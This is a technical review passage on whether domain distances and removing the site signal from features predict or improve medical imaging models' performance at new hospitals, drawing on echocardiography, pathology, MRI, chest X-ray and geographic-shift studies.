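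*ShiftGuard* (2026) found that adding a feature distance to confidence did not improve the detection of wrong answers on single images. It used a simple distance, from each image's features to the average of its class. This distance had a rank correlation of only about 0.39 with confidence, so it could have added useful information. The paper suggests that whatever the distance measures beyond confidence may be mostly noise, though a better distance might do more.

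### Distances between countries

Data from many countries provide a fairer test of distances than corrupted images, because they contain many real shifts. In *OT on the Map*, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each country and tested it on images from other countries. They measured lost accuracy relative to a model trained in the target country. If a model trained on Brazilian images is 40% accurate on Chinese images and a model trained on Chinese images is 50% accurate on them, the loss is 20%. This comparison accounts for the difficulty of the target images, which the line fitted to COCO could not do for Caltech.

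Their distance, GeoSpOT, is a Sinkhorn approximation to the Wasserstein distance. They calculated it from several kinds of input, including image or text features from a general encoder rather than the model under test. Another version used no target images, only each image's latitude and longitude, converted into features with GeoCLIP, an encoder trained to match photographs with places. They also tried plain geographic distance. The table shows how strongly each version correlated with the loss, where 1 means that a larger distance always went with a larger loss.

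| Dataset | Countries | Image or text features | GeoCLIP coordinates | Both | Geographic distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flickr photographs | 62 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Flickr captions | 62 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Satellite images | 25 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Everyday objects | 19 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Larger distances tend to go with larger losses in accuracy in all the comparisons across real domains, but the correlations are far weaker than the 0.91 from edited photographs. A straight line fitted to the image-feature distances accounts for 51% of the variation in lost accuracy for Flickr photographs but only 14% for satellite images. Each country also appears in many pairs, so there are far fewer independent observations than pairs.

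The coordinates did about as well as the images on two datasets and better than the images or text on the other two. Much of what the feature distance measures may therefore be general similarity between countries, which GeoCLIP can estimate from the location alone. Basic facts about a hospital, such as its scanner model and staining protocol, might be similarly informative, but these experiments can't show whether they are.

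Even a modest correlation can help with choosing training data, because that only requires ranking the possible sources. Zhang and colleagues chose China, Brazil and the United States as targets and allowed 2,000 training photographs from other countries. Models trained on the countries that GeoSpOT selected were more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen countries. For the United States, every version of the distance selected Canada first. Predicting how accurate a model trained on Canadian photographs would be in the United States is harder, because it also requires knowing how much accuracy a model loses at a given distance.

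## Does separation predict lost performance at an unseen hospital?

A model tends to lose more performance at hospitals whose data lie further from its training data. But no study has tested this on enough hospitals to show how accurately a developer could predict the loss at a new one. The most detailed test so far uses ultrasound images of the heart.

### Six collections of heart ultrasound

In *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026) trained U-Nets, a standard type of segmentation network, to outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. They trained one U-Net on each of five datasets and tested each network on all five, plus a sixth dataset that had no training images. The table gives the Dice scores.

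| Trained on | Unity | Consensus | CAMUS | EchoNet-Dynamic | EchoNet-Pediatric | HMC-QU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unity | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| CAMUS | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| EchoNet-Dynamic | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| EchoNet-Pediatric | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| HMC-QU | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

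Performance fell by an average of 0.15 across 25 transfers from one dataset to another. Results ranged from a gain of 0.01 (Unity to Consensus) to a loss of 0.42 (CAMUS to EchoNet-Dynamic). Both EchoNet collections come from the same institution, so the six datasets don't represent six independent hospitals.

Elyasi and colleagues also described every image with hundreds of hand-designed measurements of brightness, texture, edges and shape. From these, a logistic regression identified the dataset with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where guessing would give 0.17. It still reached 0.95 with only the 87 measurements that describe the whole image. (Each heart appears in two images, so patient leakage may inflate these figures slightly.)

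This accuracy is a single number for all six datasets, so it can't explain why some transfers lost nothing and others lost 0.42. Elyasi and colleagues therefore tried to predict the drop in Dice score on each target image. Their predictors included:

- the source model's Dice score on its own dataset, and the size of that dataset;
- how far each of the image's measurements was from the source average, in standard deviations;
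- the distance from the image to the most similar source images;
- a domain classifier's probability that the image came from the source.

They judged the predictions by R², which is one minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of the true values' squared differences from their average. Perfect predictions score 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

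| Left out when fitting | R² | Average error in Dice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All transfers to one target | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| One source–target pair | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| All transfers from one source | 0.48 | 0.10 |

Leaving out a target most closely matches the developer's situation with hospital C, provided the developer already has labelled results from several other hospitals. An R² of 0.61 is a strong result for a dataset not used in the fit. But the average error of 0.08 is more than half of the average drop, so a developer relying on the prediction could easily mistake a mild loss for a serious one, or the reverse.

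The result at a new hospital would probably be worse. Elyasi and colleagues tried six versions of the measurements, eleven sets of predictors and five kinds of regression, and these figures come from the combinations that did best on the left-out data. Many of the measurements also describe the ventricle, and so need an outline of it. An unlabelled batch from C has no expert outlines, and the model's own may be unreliable there. With only whole-image measurements, which need no outline, R² for a left-out pair was 0.42, or 0.48 after rescaling the brightness of each image.

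When Elyasi and colleagues removed the domain classifier's probabilities from the predictors, R² for a left-out pair rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.63. Distances from the source and deviations in individual measurements reached an R² of about 0.60 without any other predictors. For these datasets, how far an image was from the source data, and in what respect, was more useful than how confidently a classifier could tell them apart.

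### A correlation of −0.94 over 15 pairs

Elyasi and colleagues also compared whole datasets, using learned features as well as the hand-designed measurements. One set of learned features came from the middle of the segmentation network, and another from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. They standardised every feature, calculated the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between its distributions in two datasets, and averaged the distances across features.

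Six datasets form 15 pairs. For each pair, the researchers averaged the Dice scores of the two transfers, or used the single available score if the pair included Consensus. With the segmentation network's features, distance and Dice had a Pearson correlation of −0.94. The researchers also fitted a line to 14 pairs, used it to predict the Dice score of the remaining pair, and repeated this for every pair. The table compares the strongest result for each kind of feature with the result after removing CAMUS.

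| Features and distance | Correlation, all pairs | Correlation, no CAMUS | R² for left-out pairs | R², no CAMUS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Segmentation network, Wasserstein | −0.94 | −0.77 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Autoencoder, Wasserstein | −0.83 | −0.53 | 0.59 | −0.16 |
| Whole-image measurements, central moments | −0.85 | 0.00 | 0.64 | −0.64 |

The 15 pairs are far from independent because each dataset appears in five of them. When one pair is left out, eight of the remaining 14 still include one of its two datasets, so the line is fitted to results from both.

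CAMUS is also in all five of the pairs with the lowest Dice scores. A yes-or-no variable for whether a pair includes CAMUS, which requires no image measurements, has a correlation of −0.85 with Dice when calculated from the published scores. This is as strong as the best result for the hand-designed measurements and slightly stronger than the autoencoder's. A distance can therefore correlate strongly with Dice here just by separating CAMUS from the other datasets.

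Removing any dataset other than CAMUS left the segmentation network's R² between 0.82 and 0.89. Elyasi and colleagues tested whether losing any five pairs could lower R² as much as removing CAMUS did, by trying all 3,003 ways of keeping ten pairs. Only about 0.1% of these gave an R² as low as 0.37, the value without CAMUS. Some decline was likely, because removing CAMUS reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 0.093 to 0.052, which leaves less variation for a distance to explain.

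The remaining correlation of −0.77 still suggests that the segmentation network's features are informative about transfer. With MMD, they also did better than the other features, with an R² of 0.75 for left-out pairs. This fits the expectation that a model's own features are the most relevant to its errors. But central moment discrepancy on the same features gave an R² of −0.32, so the choice of distance mattered a great deal. Elyasi and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They compared five distances on eight kinds of features, so −0.94 is the best of 40 results.

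### One distance for two directions

A model trained on CAMUS scored 0.51 on EchoNet-Dynamic, while one trained on EchoNet-Dynamic scored 0.79 on CAMUS. Each model scored about 0.93 on its own dataset. The Wasserstein distance, MMD, Fréchet distance and proxy A-distance between two datasets are the same whichever one is the source, so any prediction based only on these distances must be the same for both transfers. The best single prediction is 0.65, which is off by 0.14 for each transfer.

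The correlation of −0.94 doesn't reflect this problem, because it uses each pair's average score across the two directions. Elyasi and colleagues tested ten pairs in both directions, and the two scores differed by 0.09 on average, about as much as the standard deviation between pairs. Even a symmetric distance that predicted every pair's average perfectly would therefore miss much of what a developer needs to know.

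The asymmetry makes sense if one dataset is more varied than the other. Suppose a feature is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in one dataset and from 0 to 3 in another. The Wasserstein distance is 1 in both directions, but training on the wider dataset covers the narrower one's whole range, while training on the narrower dataset covers only a third of the wider one's.

Elyasi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for CAMUS, which came from one centre with one scanner model and has 1,600 training images, compared with 14,930 in EchoNet-Dynamic. Size alone doesn't explain the drop, because the HMC-QU model lost 0.17 on average with only 288 training images, while the CAMUS model lost 0.32. The distance from each target image to its nearest source images changes when source and target are swapped, which may be why it was among the more useful predictors of the drop.

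### What cropping changed

An ultrasound scan is a fan-shaped picture on a dark background, and each dataset frames the fan differently. Elyasi and colleagues trained a separate network to find the fan, blacked out everything else, cropped the image to the fan and resized it without distortion. All the Dice scores above come from images prepared this way.

These steps raised the HMC-QU model's score from 0.30 to 0.78 on EchoNet-Dynamic and from 0.24 to 0.63 on CAMUS. The published scores improved for 19 of the 25 transfers, although the score for CAMUS to EchoNet-Dynamic fell from 0.54 to 0.51. Part of the apparent difference between hospitals therefore came from how people had prepared the files.

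Cropping removed about three-quarters of the HMC-QU model's performance drop on EchoNet-Dynamic, but a classifier could still identify the dataset with 97% accuracy. Rescaling the brightness of the cropped images barely changed that accuracy either.

The scanner's manufacturer was also a poor predictor of performance. CAMUS contains only images from GE machines, while Unity contains images from GE and Philips. The CAMUS model scored 0.58 on Unity's GE images and 0.61 on its Philips images. The test included only 16 GE images, so the small difference means little, but the scores show no sign that sharing a manufacturer helped.

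### Earlier studies of slides and brain scans

The Wasserstein average that Elyasi and colleagues used closely resembles an older measure from pathology. Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology*, proposed it as the "representation shift". It uses the last convolutional layer of a network, which consists of filters that each respond to some visual pattern. For each filter, they recorded its average response to every image and compared the responses in the two domains:

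R = (1/L) Σ W(source responses of filter i, target responses of filter i)

where L is the number of filters and W is the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance. They trained two kinds of network to recognise tumour patches from three medical centres that used the same scanner model. They then tested the networks on two other centres, each with a different scanner.

One of the networks was 88% accurate on new slides from the training scanner but only 51% and 78% accurate at the other centres. When Stacke and colleagues randomly altered the colours of the training images, the network's accuracy was 87% on the training scanner and 80% and 82% elsewhere. The representation shift also fell sharply. They plotted all the results together and found a clear negative correlation between shift and accuracy, but gave no coefficient.

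Much of that pattern comes from differences in how they trained the networks, because there were only two new centres. It is therefore better evidence for choosing between models at one hospital than for predicting how one model will do at different hospitals. Stacke and colleagues note that the relation isn't exact because accuracy also depends on the layers after the one they measured. They report a high correlation between their measure and lost performance over many more types of shift in *Measuring Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology* (2021). Nisar, Vasiljević and colleagues also found a strong correlation in *Towards Measuring Domain Shift in Histopathological Stain Translation in an Unsupervised Manner* (2022), but across tissue stains instead of hospitals.

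In the later study *Detecting domain shift in multiple instance learning for digital pathology*, Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2023) tested the representation shift at a hospital in another country. They trained ten models to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. These models learn from one label per slide and give each patch an attention score that determines how much the patch affects the result. The researchers also proposed their own measure, the Fréchet Domain Distance, which averages the features of the 64 highest-attention patches on each slide and then calculates the Fréchet distance between the two sets of slides.

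They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which summarises how well yes-or-no predictions match the labels. For each model, they correlated the drop in this score with each measure of shift, then averaged the correlations over the ten models.

| Measure | Average correlation with the drop |
| --- | --- |
| Fréchet distance, 64 patches with most attention | 0.70 |
| Fréchet distance, features from the last layer before the output | 0.61 |
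| Representation shift, 64 patches with most attention | 0.56 |
| Uncertainty of a group of models | 0.45 |
| Difference of confidences | −0.29 |

The difference of confidences, which worked well on natural photographs, had the wrong sign here. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues suggest that overconfident predictions may be the cause.

The correlations come from 302 slides at one new hospital, grouped into five overlapping test sets: one for all the slides, one for each of two types of lymph-node surgery, and one for each of two types of cancer. Even with five independent test sets, a correlation of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.48 to 0.98. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues also chose 64 patches after comparing different numbers of patches on the same data.

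The models did better on the new hospital's ductal cancers, the most common type, than on slides from the training source, with an average AUROC of 0.92 compared with 0.87. A distance can't be negative, so it can't indicate an improvement. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a problem in practice.

### A threshold for similar scanners

Developers also need to know how large a distance is acceptable. Schat and colleagues designed their Data Representativeness Criterion for this purpose. It is the comparison with two reference distributions mentioned earlier. If P is a smooth distribution fitted to the domain classifier's output probabilities, then

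DRC = KL(P ‖ similar) / KL(P ‖ dissimilar)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The "similar" reference is concentrated around 0.5, where the classifier can't distinguish the scanners, and the "dissimilar" reference is uniform over all probabilities. A value below 1 means P is closer to the "similar" reference, so the source data should represent the target well enough.

Schat and colleagues tested the criterion on their simulated MRI scanners. For each of the six new scanners, they trained two networks to classify brain tissue, one on labelled patches from the new scanner alone and the other on those patches plus the original scanner's data. Adding the original data generally helped for the three scanners most similar to the original, but was harmful for the fourth. With 1,000 new patches from each of five scans, the error was 12% for the network trained on the new data alone and 35%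 for the one trained on both.

The criterion was always below 1 for the most similar scanner and always above 1 for the fourth. For the two in between, the result depended on how narrow the "similar" reference was. Schat and colleagues suggest choosing its width according to how much lost performance is acceptable. But their example uses scanners on which they already know the model's performance, and we don't know its performance at hospital C.

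They also couldn't calculate the criterion for the two most different scanners, because nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and no valid distribution fitted them. Pathology features often separate hospitals this clearly, so the criterion may be undefined for many real comparisons. They could calculate the proxy A-distance, which was close to 2 for both scanners, but with 1,000 new patches per scan, the network trained on both sources of data had an error of 84% on one and 46% on the other.

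### Distances that mislead at real sites

*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) reports mixed results from five hospitals. The study tested a prediction model on each hospital in turn after developing it on the other four, and used a generative model to estimate how similar each new patient was to those in the development data. At Hospital 4, errors rose gradually as patients became less similar, then sharply in the least similar tenth. At Hospital 5, a more pronounced gap in performance remained after accounting for similarity, so the model may be less reliable there than its internal results suggested.

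A new dataset can appear closer to the source than the source's own test images. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) applied models trained on ISIC, a large archive of skin-lesion images, to another collection, PAD-UFES. In one group of models, the median squared Mahalanobis distance was 13.5 for the ISIC test images but only 8.6 for PAD-UFES, and it was lower for PAD-UFES in all 13 saved models. A developer who treated a small distance as reassurance would have trusted these models more on PAD-UFES than on ISIC.

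### Estimates from the model's outputs

The developer can also estimate performance from the model's predictions on C's images. This method's main practical advantage over the regression of Elyasi and colleagues is that it doesn't require labelled results from many other hospitals.

MOVAL, the tool from Li and colleagues that adjusts a model's confidence class by class, learns the adjustment from labelled source images and assumes that it also holds at the target. For segmentation, it estimates the Dice score as

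2 × (sum of probabilities inside the predicted outline) / (area of the outline + sum of probabilities over the whole image)

Suppose the model outlines 100 pixels whose adjusted probabilities add up to 90, and the probabilities outside the outline add up to 10. The estimate is then 2 × 90 / (100 + 100) = 0.90.

Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on data from new institutions or scanners:

- **Skin lesions:** seven datasets from institutions that had supplied no training data.
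- **Prostate MRI:** five datasets from other institutions.
- **Heart MRI:** four sites, with a fifth as the source.
- **Brain lesions on MRI:** 565 scans from 12 scanners, with another scanner as the source.

In classification tasks, the estimated accuracy was off by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. For Dice scores, the error fell from 7.1 to 3.4 points on heart scans, and from 16.1 to 7.7 points on prostate and brain scans. These averages combine data from real hospitals with artificially altered images, and of the 197 shifts in the classification tests, only the seven skin-lesion datasets were real. Li and colleagues also chose different combinations of confidence scores for different tasks and metrics, and a developer would have to choose without knowing the results at C.

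MOVAL works best when the source and target have the same labelling standards and similar patients. These conditions are more likely to hold for a new scanner at a similar hospital than for a hospital with different patients. Li and colleagues recommend checking the adjustment on a small labelled sample if the shift could be severe.

### Ranking chest X-ray models

Sometimes the developer only needs to choose the best of several models for hospital C. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, adapted an existing method for this, based on pseudo-labels, which are temporary labels that may be wrong. For each candidate model, the method has five steps:

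1. Predict the probability of pneumonia for every unlabelled target image and divide the images into, say, ten groups of equal size, from lowest probability to highest.
2. Label every image in one group "normal" and add an equal number of real pneumonia images from the source. Train a small classifier on these and measure its AUROC on other labelled source images.
3. Label the same group "pneumonia", add real normal images from the source, and do the same.
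4. Subtract the second AUROC from the first. If the group really is normal, the result might be 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45. If it is a mixture, both classifiers learn from many wrong labels, and the result might be 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05.
5. Combine the sizes of these differences over all the groups. A high score means that the model sorts the target images into groups with little mixing.

Larrea and colleagues used labelled X-rays from three sources, MIMIC-CXR, NIH and CheXpert, and tested on PadChest, a Spanish dataset that none of the six models had seen in training. They trained a small network on each model's frozen features and compared the method's ranking of the models with their true AUROC on PadChest. The Spearman correlation was 0.94 for all three sources. With six models, that means each ranking was correct except for one swapped pair of neighbours.

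Ranking the models by their AUROC on held-out source images did almost as well, with correlations of 1.00, 0.83 and 0.94. The pseudo-label method had a clearer advantage with few labelled images for evaluation. With 50 from CheXpert, its average correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the source AUROC. When the models classified images by comparing them with text descriptions, without training on the source labels, the source AUROC did better for two of the three sources.

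Larrea and colleagues also made the task easier by resampling PadChest so that pneumonia was as common as in the source, a step that requires the target labels. They say the method doesn't need this step, but the correlation of 0.94 comes from tests that used it. The result is a ranking, so it doesn't show whether even the best model is good enough to use.

Source performance doesn't always predict performance on other data. For detecting a collapsed lung on X-rays, *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models* (2026) found that the ranking of two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, reversed on another dataset. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) compared six models whose accuracy on internal test data differed by only one percentage point. The one with the highest validation accuracy did worst on external data. Source scores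 may be enough to identify a clearly weaker model, but they are much less useful for choosing between nearly tied models.

### Which targets were truly held out?

A target is fully held out only if its labels were not used to train the model, fit the prediction or choose the method. The table applies this standard to the main results. It leaves out CRoMa, whose correlations at unseen centres concern shortcuts that researchers deliberately added to the training data.

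| Study | Sites | Predictor | Outcome | Strength | Target held out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elyasi and colleagues, regression | 6 datasets | Image differences, source quality and size | Drop in Dice | R² 0.61 | From fitting, but not from choosing the best combination |
| Elyasi and colleagues, distance | 6 datasets, 15 pairs | Wasserstein distance, model's features | Average Dice of a pair | r = −0.94 (−0.77 without CAMUS) | No, other pairs include the same datasets |
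| Stacke and colleagues, 2019 | 2 new centres | Representation shift | Accuracy | Negative, no coefficient | From training; no prediction tested |
| Pocevičiūtė and colleagues | 1 new hospital, 5 overlapping test sets | Fréchet distance, 64 patches | Drop in Matthews coefficient | r = 0.70 | From training, but not from choosing the 64 patches |
| Schat and colleagues | 7 simulated scanners | Data Representativeness Criterion | Whether source data help | Correct for the clearest cases, undefined for two scanners | No, threshold chosen using known results |
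| Li and colleagues | 4–12 new sites or scanners per task | Adjusted confidence | Accuracy or Dice | Average error 3–8 points, including artificial shifts | From training and adjustment |
| Larrea and colleagues | 1 new dataset, 3 sources | Pseudo-label discrepancy | Ranking of 6 models | ρ = 0.94 | From training, but labels used to match disease rates |

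## Does removing the domain signal improve performance at new sites?

Comparing hospitals can show that domain separation and lost performance tend to occur together, but not that one causes the other. Researchers can test for causation by removing the domain signal from the features and checking whether the model then does better at a new site. In the tests closest to this design, performance improved by about one percentage point or less.

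An experiment would ideally change only the domain signal, then measure how separable the sites are in the features the task classifier uses and how well that classifier performs at a site not used in training. In practice, the removal method might also reduce noise or give the encoder useful extra training, so a gain could have another cause. If performance doesn't improve, the domain signal may have been harmless, or the method may have removed useful information along with it.

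### Domain-adversarial training

The best-known method trains an encoder to defeat a domain classifier. Ajakan and colleagues introduced it for small networks in 2014. Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues, including Ajakan, developed it for deeper networks in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2016). The encoder and the task classifier together minimise

(task loss on the source) − λ × (loss of the domain classifier)

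The domain classifier's loss is high when it can't tell the domains apart, so the minus sign rewards the encoder for confusing it. The weight λ sets how much this counts compared with the task. For the tumour classifier, training would repeat these steps:

1. Draw one labelled patch from the source hospitals and one unlabelled patch from hospital C, and compute their features.
2. Predict the tissue of the source patch and the domain of both patches.
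3. Adjust the task classifier to reduce its error on the tissue.
4. Adjust the domain classifier to reduce its error on the domain.
5. Adjust the encoder to reduce the tissue error and increase the domain error.

Ganin and colleagues carry out the last step with a gradient reversal layer. It passes the features to the domain classifier unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient that flows back to the encoder.

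In Ajakan and colleagues' version, the correction for a patch is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the domain classifier assigns to the correct domain. With the same classifier weights, the correction at p = 0.99 is one fortieth as large as at p = 0.60. The encoder can therefore receive very small corrections when the domains are easiest to separate, as they often are in pathology.

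Ajakan and colleagues' network classified product reviews from the target domain more accurately than an ordinary network or a support vector machine. They held back a tenth of the labelled source data and stopped training when the error on it was lowest. This rule needs no target labels, but it can't detect a harmful alignment like the one in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample.

Later comparisons were less encouraging. In 2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, introduced a collection of image tests called DomainBed. They compared ordinary training with methods designed for unseen domains, including domain-adversarial training, and gave every method the same networks and opportunity for tuning. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Their setting was harder than Ajakan and colleagues', because the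 methods could reduce differences between the source domains but had no images from the target domain.

### Tests at new hospitals and under new conditions

The leave-one-site-out study by Vanchhay and colleagues comes closest to the experiment the developer needs. They classified stomach slides from five Korean hospitals as malignant or normal. Subtracting each hospital's average feature vector reduced the accuracy of identifying the hospital from 91% to 71%. With their main classifier, the average AUROC at the held-out hospital rose from 0.820 to 0.827, and the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.002 to 0.016.

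They also tried the subtraction with simpler classifiers and two patch sizes. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.002 to +0.009 and was positive in five of six comparisons, counting the main one. This suggests a small benefit, but all six comparisons used the same hospitals and slides.

AUROC may not be the best measure of this correction's effect. With a linear classifier, subtracting one vector from all of a hospital's slides changes every score there by the same amount, so their order stays the same. The subtraction can therefore improve AUROC only by changing what the classifier learns from the source hospitals. It should have more effect on accuracy at a fixed threshold, but Vanchhay and colleagues describe the accuracy gains as small and inconsistent. With one classifier, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 73.4%.

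Subtracting each hospital's average can also remove a real difference between patients. At one of the hospitals 49% of slides were malignant, and at another 29%. If a feature equals 1 for malignant slides and 0 for normal ones, its averages at these hospitals are 0.49 and 0.29. After subtraction, normal slides that had the same value at both hospitals have different ones, −0.49 at the first and −0.29 at the second.

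Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, removed selected features instead. They wanted to predict whether prostate cancer would return within five years of surgery. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the 768 features of the encoder H0-mini. This type of network rewrites a feature vector as a longer one in which most values should be close to zero. Each of the 3,840 new features is meant to record something more specific.

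Witte and colleagues had the same tissue samples scanned on two machines, then trained a linear classifier to use the new features to tell the scanners apart. The features with the highest weights were the ones that most strongly indicated the second scanner. They set those features to zero and trained the relapse classifier on images from the first scanner only. The table gives the relapse classifier's AUROC, in percent.

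| Test images | Original features | Sparse features | 256 masked | 3,500 masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First scanner | 68.2 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Second scanner | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 69.1 |
| Another part of the prostate | 65.4 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| Thinner slices | 60.5 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Thicker slices | 58.2 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| Much longer staining | 61.7 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
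| Average of the last four | 61.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

Masking 3,500 features raised the average under unseen conditions by 0.7 points compared with the original features, or 1.3 points compared with the unmasked sparse ones. Masking more features also raised a variant of the robustness index. But the validation images came only from the two scanners, and masking 256 features worked best on those images. If a developer had chosen that number, the model would have scored 61.0 under unseen conditions, slightly worse than with the original features.

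It is also doubtful that removing the scanner signal produced the gain, which may have come from using fewer features instead. The original classifier did as well on the second scanner as on the first, so the difference between scanners had not hurt its performance. All four unseen conditions used the first scanner. Because the masking began with the features that pointed most strongly to the second scanner, the 340 features left at the end include those that pointed most strongly to the first.

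### Larger gains at familiar hospitals

Yang, Zhong and colleagues report a much larger improvement in *Improving Generalization of Deep Learning for Brain Metastases Segmentation Across Institutions* (2026). They used MRI scans from four public collections, covering 740 patients whose cancer had spread to the brain. They trained an autoencoder to compress each scan into 512 numbers and rebuild it, while penalizing the MMD between the hospitals' compressed scans. They then trained a standard segmentation network on the rebuilt scans.

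A logistic regression identified the hospital from the autoencoder's features with 91% accuracy before this adaptation and 50% afterwards. One of the four hospitals supplied 323 of the 740 patients, so always naming it would be right about 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing evenly. After the adaptation, the classifier named that hospital for most scans and was only slightly more accurate than if it had always done so. The adaptation had therefore removed most of what this classifier could use to tell the hospitals apart.

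The average F1 score for finding individual tumours rose from 0.700 to 0.778, with gains at all four hospitals. The test used different patients from the training set, but all four hospitals had supplied training scans, so it didn't measure performance at new sites. Yang, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that testing at external hospitals would provide stronger evidence.

The fall in separability may also have little to do with the gain in F1. The 512 numbers became less informative about the hospital, but the segmentation network received the rebuilt scans, not those numbers. The autoencoder has direct connections that carry fine detail from the original scan to the rebuilt one, bypassing the 512 numbers. The rebuilt scans looked almost identical to the originals, so the hospital may still have been identifiable from them.

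At the largest hospital, the new method raised F1 over ordinary training from 0.702 to 0.792 when the networks trained on four hospitals, but lowered it from 0.819 to 0.772 when they trained on two. The method therefore recovered most of the F1 that ordinary training lost when hospitals were added, but it did not beat the simpler ordinary network trained on two.

Fine-tuning has produced more consistent gains in pathology. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* used public images of sections from the same tissue, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. Software aligned the images, so each location had a matching patch under all 91 combinations of stain and scanner. The encoder had to find a patch's match among 900 patches from another combination. All 900 had the same stain and scanner, so the encoder had to rely on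 the tissue to tell them apart.

The fine-tuning changed seven encoders through small added sets of weights, amounting to less than 5% of each encoder. The robustness index, which measures whether biology outweighs site among informative neighbours, rose by 0.05 to 0.37. New classifiers trained on the features also did better on average:

- **Slide classification:** over 38 tasks from CPTAC, a public cancer collection, the average AUROC rose by 0.009 to 0.038.
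- **Gene activity:** over nine tasks, the average correlation between predicted and measured activity rose by 0.002 to 0.017.

If the site signal was hurting the encoders' performance, those that lost more of it should have improved more. The published values partly fit this. Across the seven encoders, the rise in the index correlates with the gain on CPTAC (Spearman 0.57) and with the gain in predicting gene activity (0.75). But the encoders with the lowest index before fine-tuning were also among the weakest on both tasks, so they may have had the most to gain from any further training. Fine-tuning an encoder on the same images without matching across scanners and stains would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study didn't do this.

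Removing the domain signal made some results worse. On a set of patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. Cancer type and hospital are closely linked in that archive, so the encoders may have lost a shortcut that had inflated their scores. They may instead have lost useful biological information, and the study doesn't establish which. Calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, worsened for four of the seven encoders.

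*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* found similar gains with ten encoders. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and the average correlation for gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. Before fine-tuning, automatic clusters of Phikon-v2's features on Camelyon partly matched the hospitals and did not match tumour status at all. Afterwards, they matched tumour status fairly well and the hospitals hardly at all, although none of the five hospitals had supplied data for the fine-tuning.

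This is good evidence that an encoder can learn to ignore stains and scanners at hospitals it hasn't seen. It is weaker evidence about how much an existing classifier's performance drops at another hospital, because the slide and gene scores measure how useful the features are for new classifiers. The paper notes that the robustness index doesn't directly measure robustness on specific tasks under a shift.

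### Low distance after adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training can make a new domain's features more similar to the training domain's without making the two indistinguishable. In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, Duc-Vinh Tran examined 13 saved models that classify skin lesions. The models were trained on labelled images from ISIC and unlabelled images from PAD-UFES, with a domain classifier trained to tell the two apart. Each model represented a lesion with only 16 features.

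Tran calculated eight scores for how unusual each image was. Five were distances: the Mahalanobis distance, the angle to the nearest class average, and the distance to the 1st, 10th and 50th nearest training image. The other three used the density of the training features, the classifier's outputs, or a combination of features and outputs. If a score works, it should usually be higher for PAD-UFES images than for ISIC test images, giving an AUROC well above 0.5.

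The average AUROCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.45, with most near 0.40, so PAD-UFES images tended to score as slightly more typical of the training data than ISIC's own test images. But Tran also trained new classifiers to distinguish the two sources using the same 16 features. Two linear classifiers had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.75, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.80 to 0.81. For bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.81 would correspond to a proxy A-distance of roughly 0.6 to 0.9.

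A low distance is therefore poor evidence that an adversarially trained model is safe to use. Adversarial training trains the encoder to move the target's features towards the source's. If it moves them close to the average of a lesion class, their distances from that average will be small, whatever the true diagnosis.

The features may still contain domain signal even if the domain classifier used in training fails to detect it. The encoder was trained to confuse that particular classifier while both were changing, so a different classifier might still succeed. To find out whether the signal is gone, a developer has to freeze the encoder and train new classifiers of several kinds on its features.

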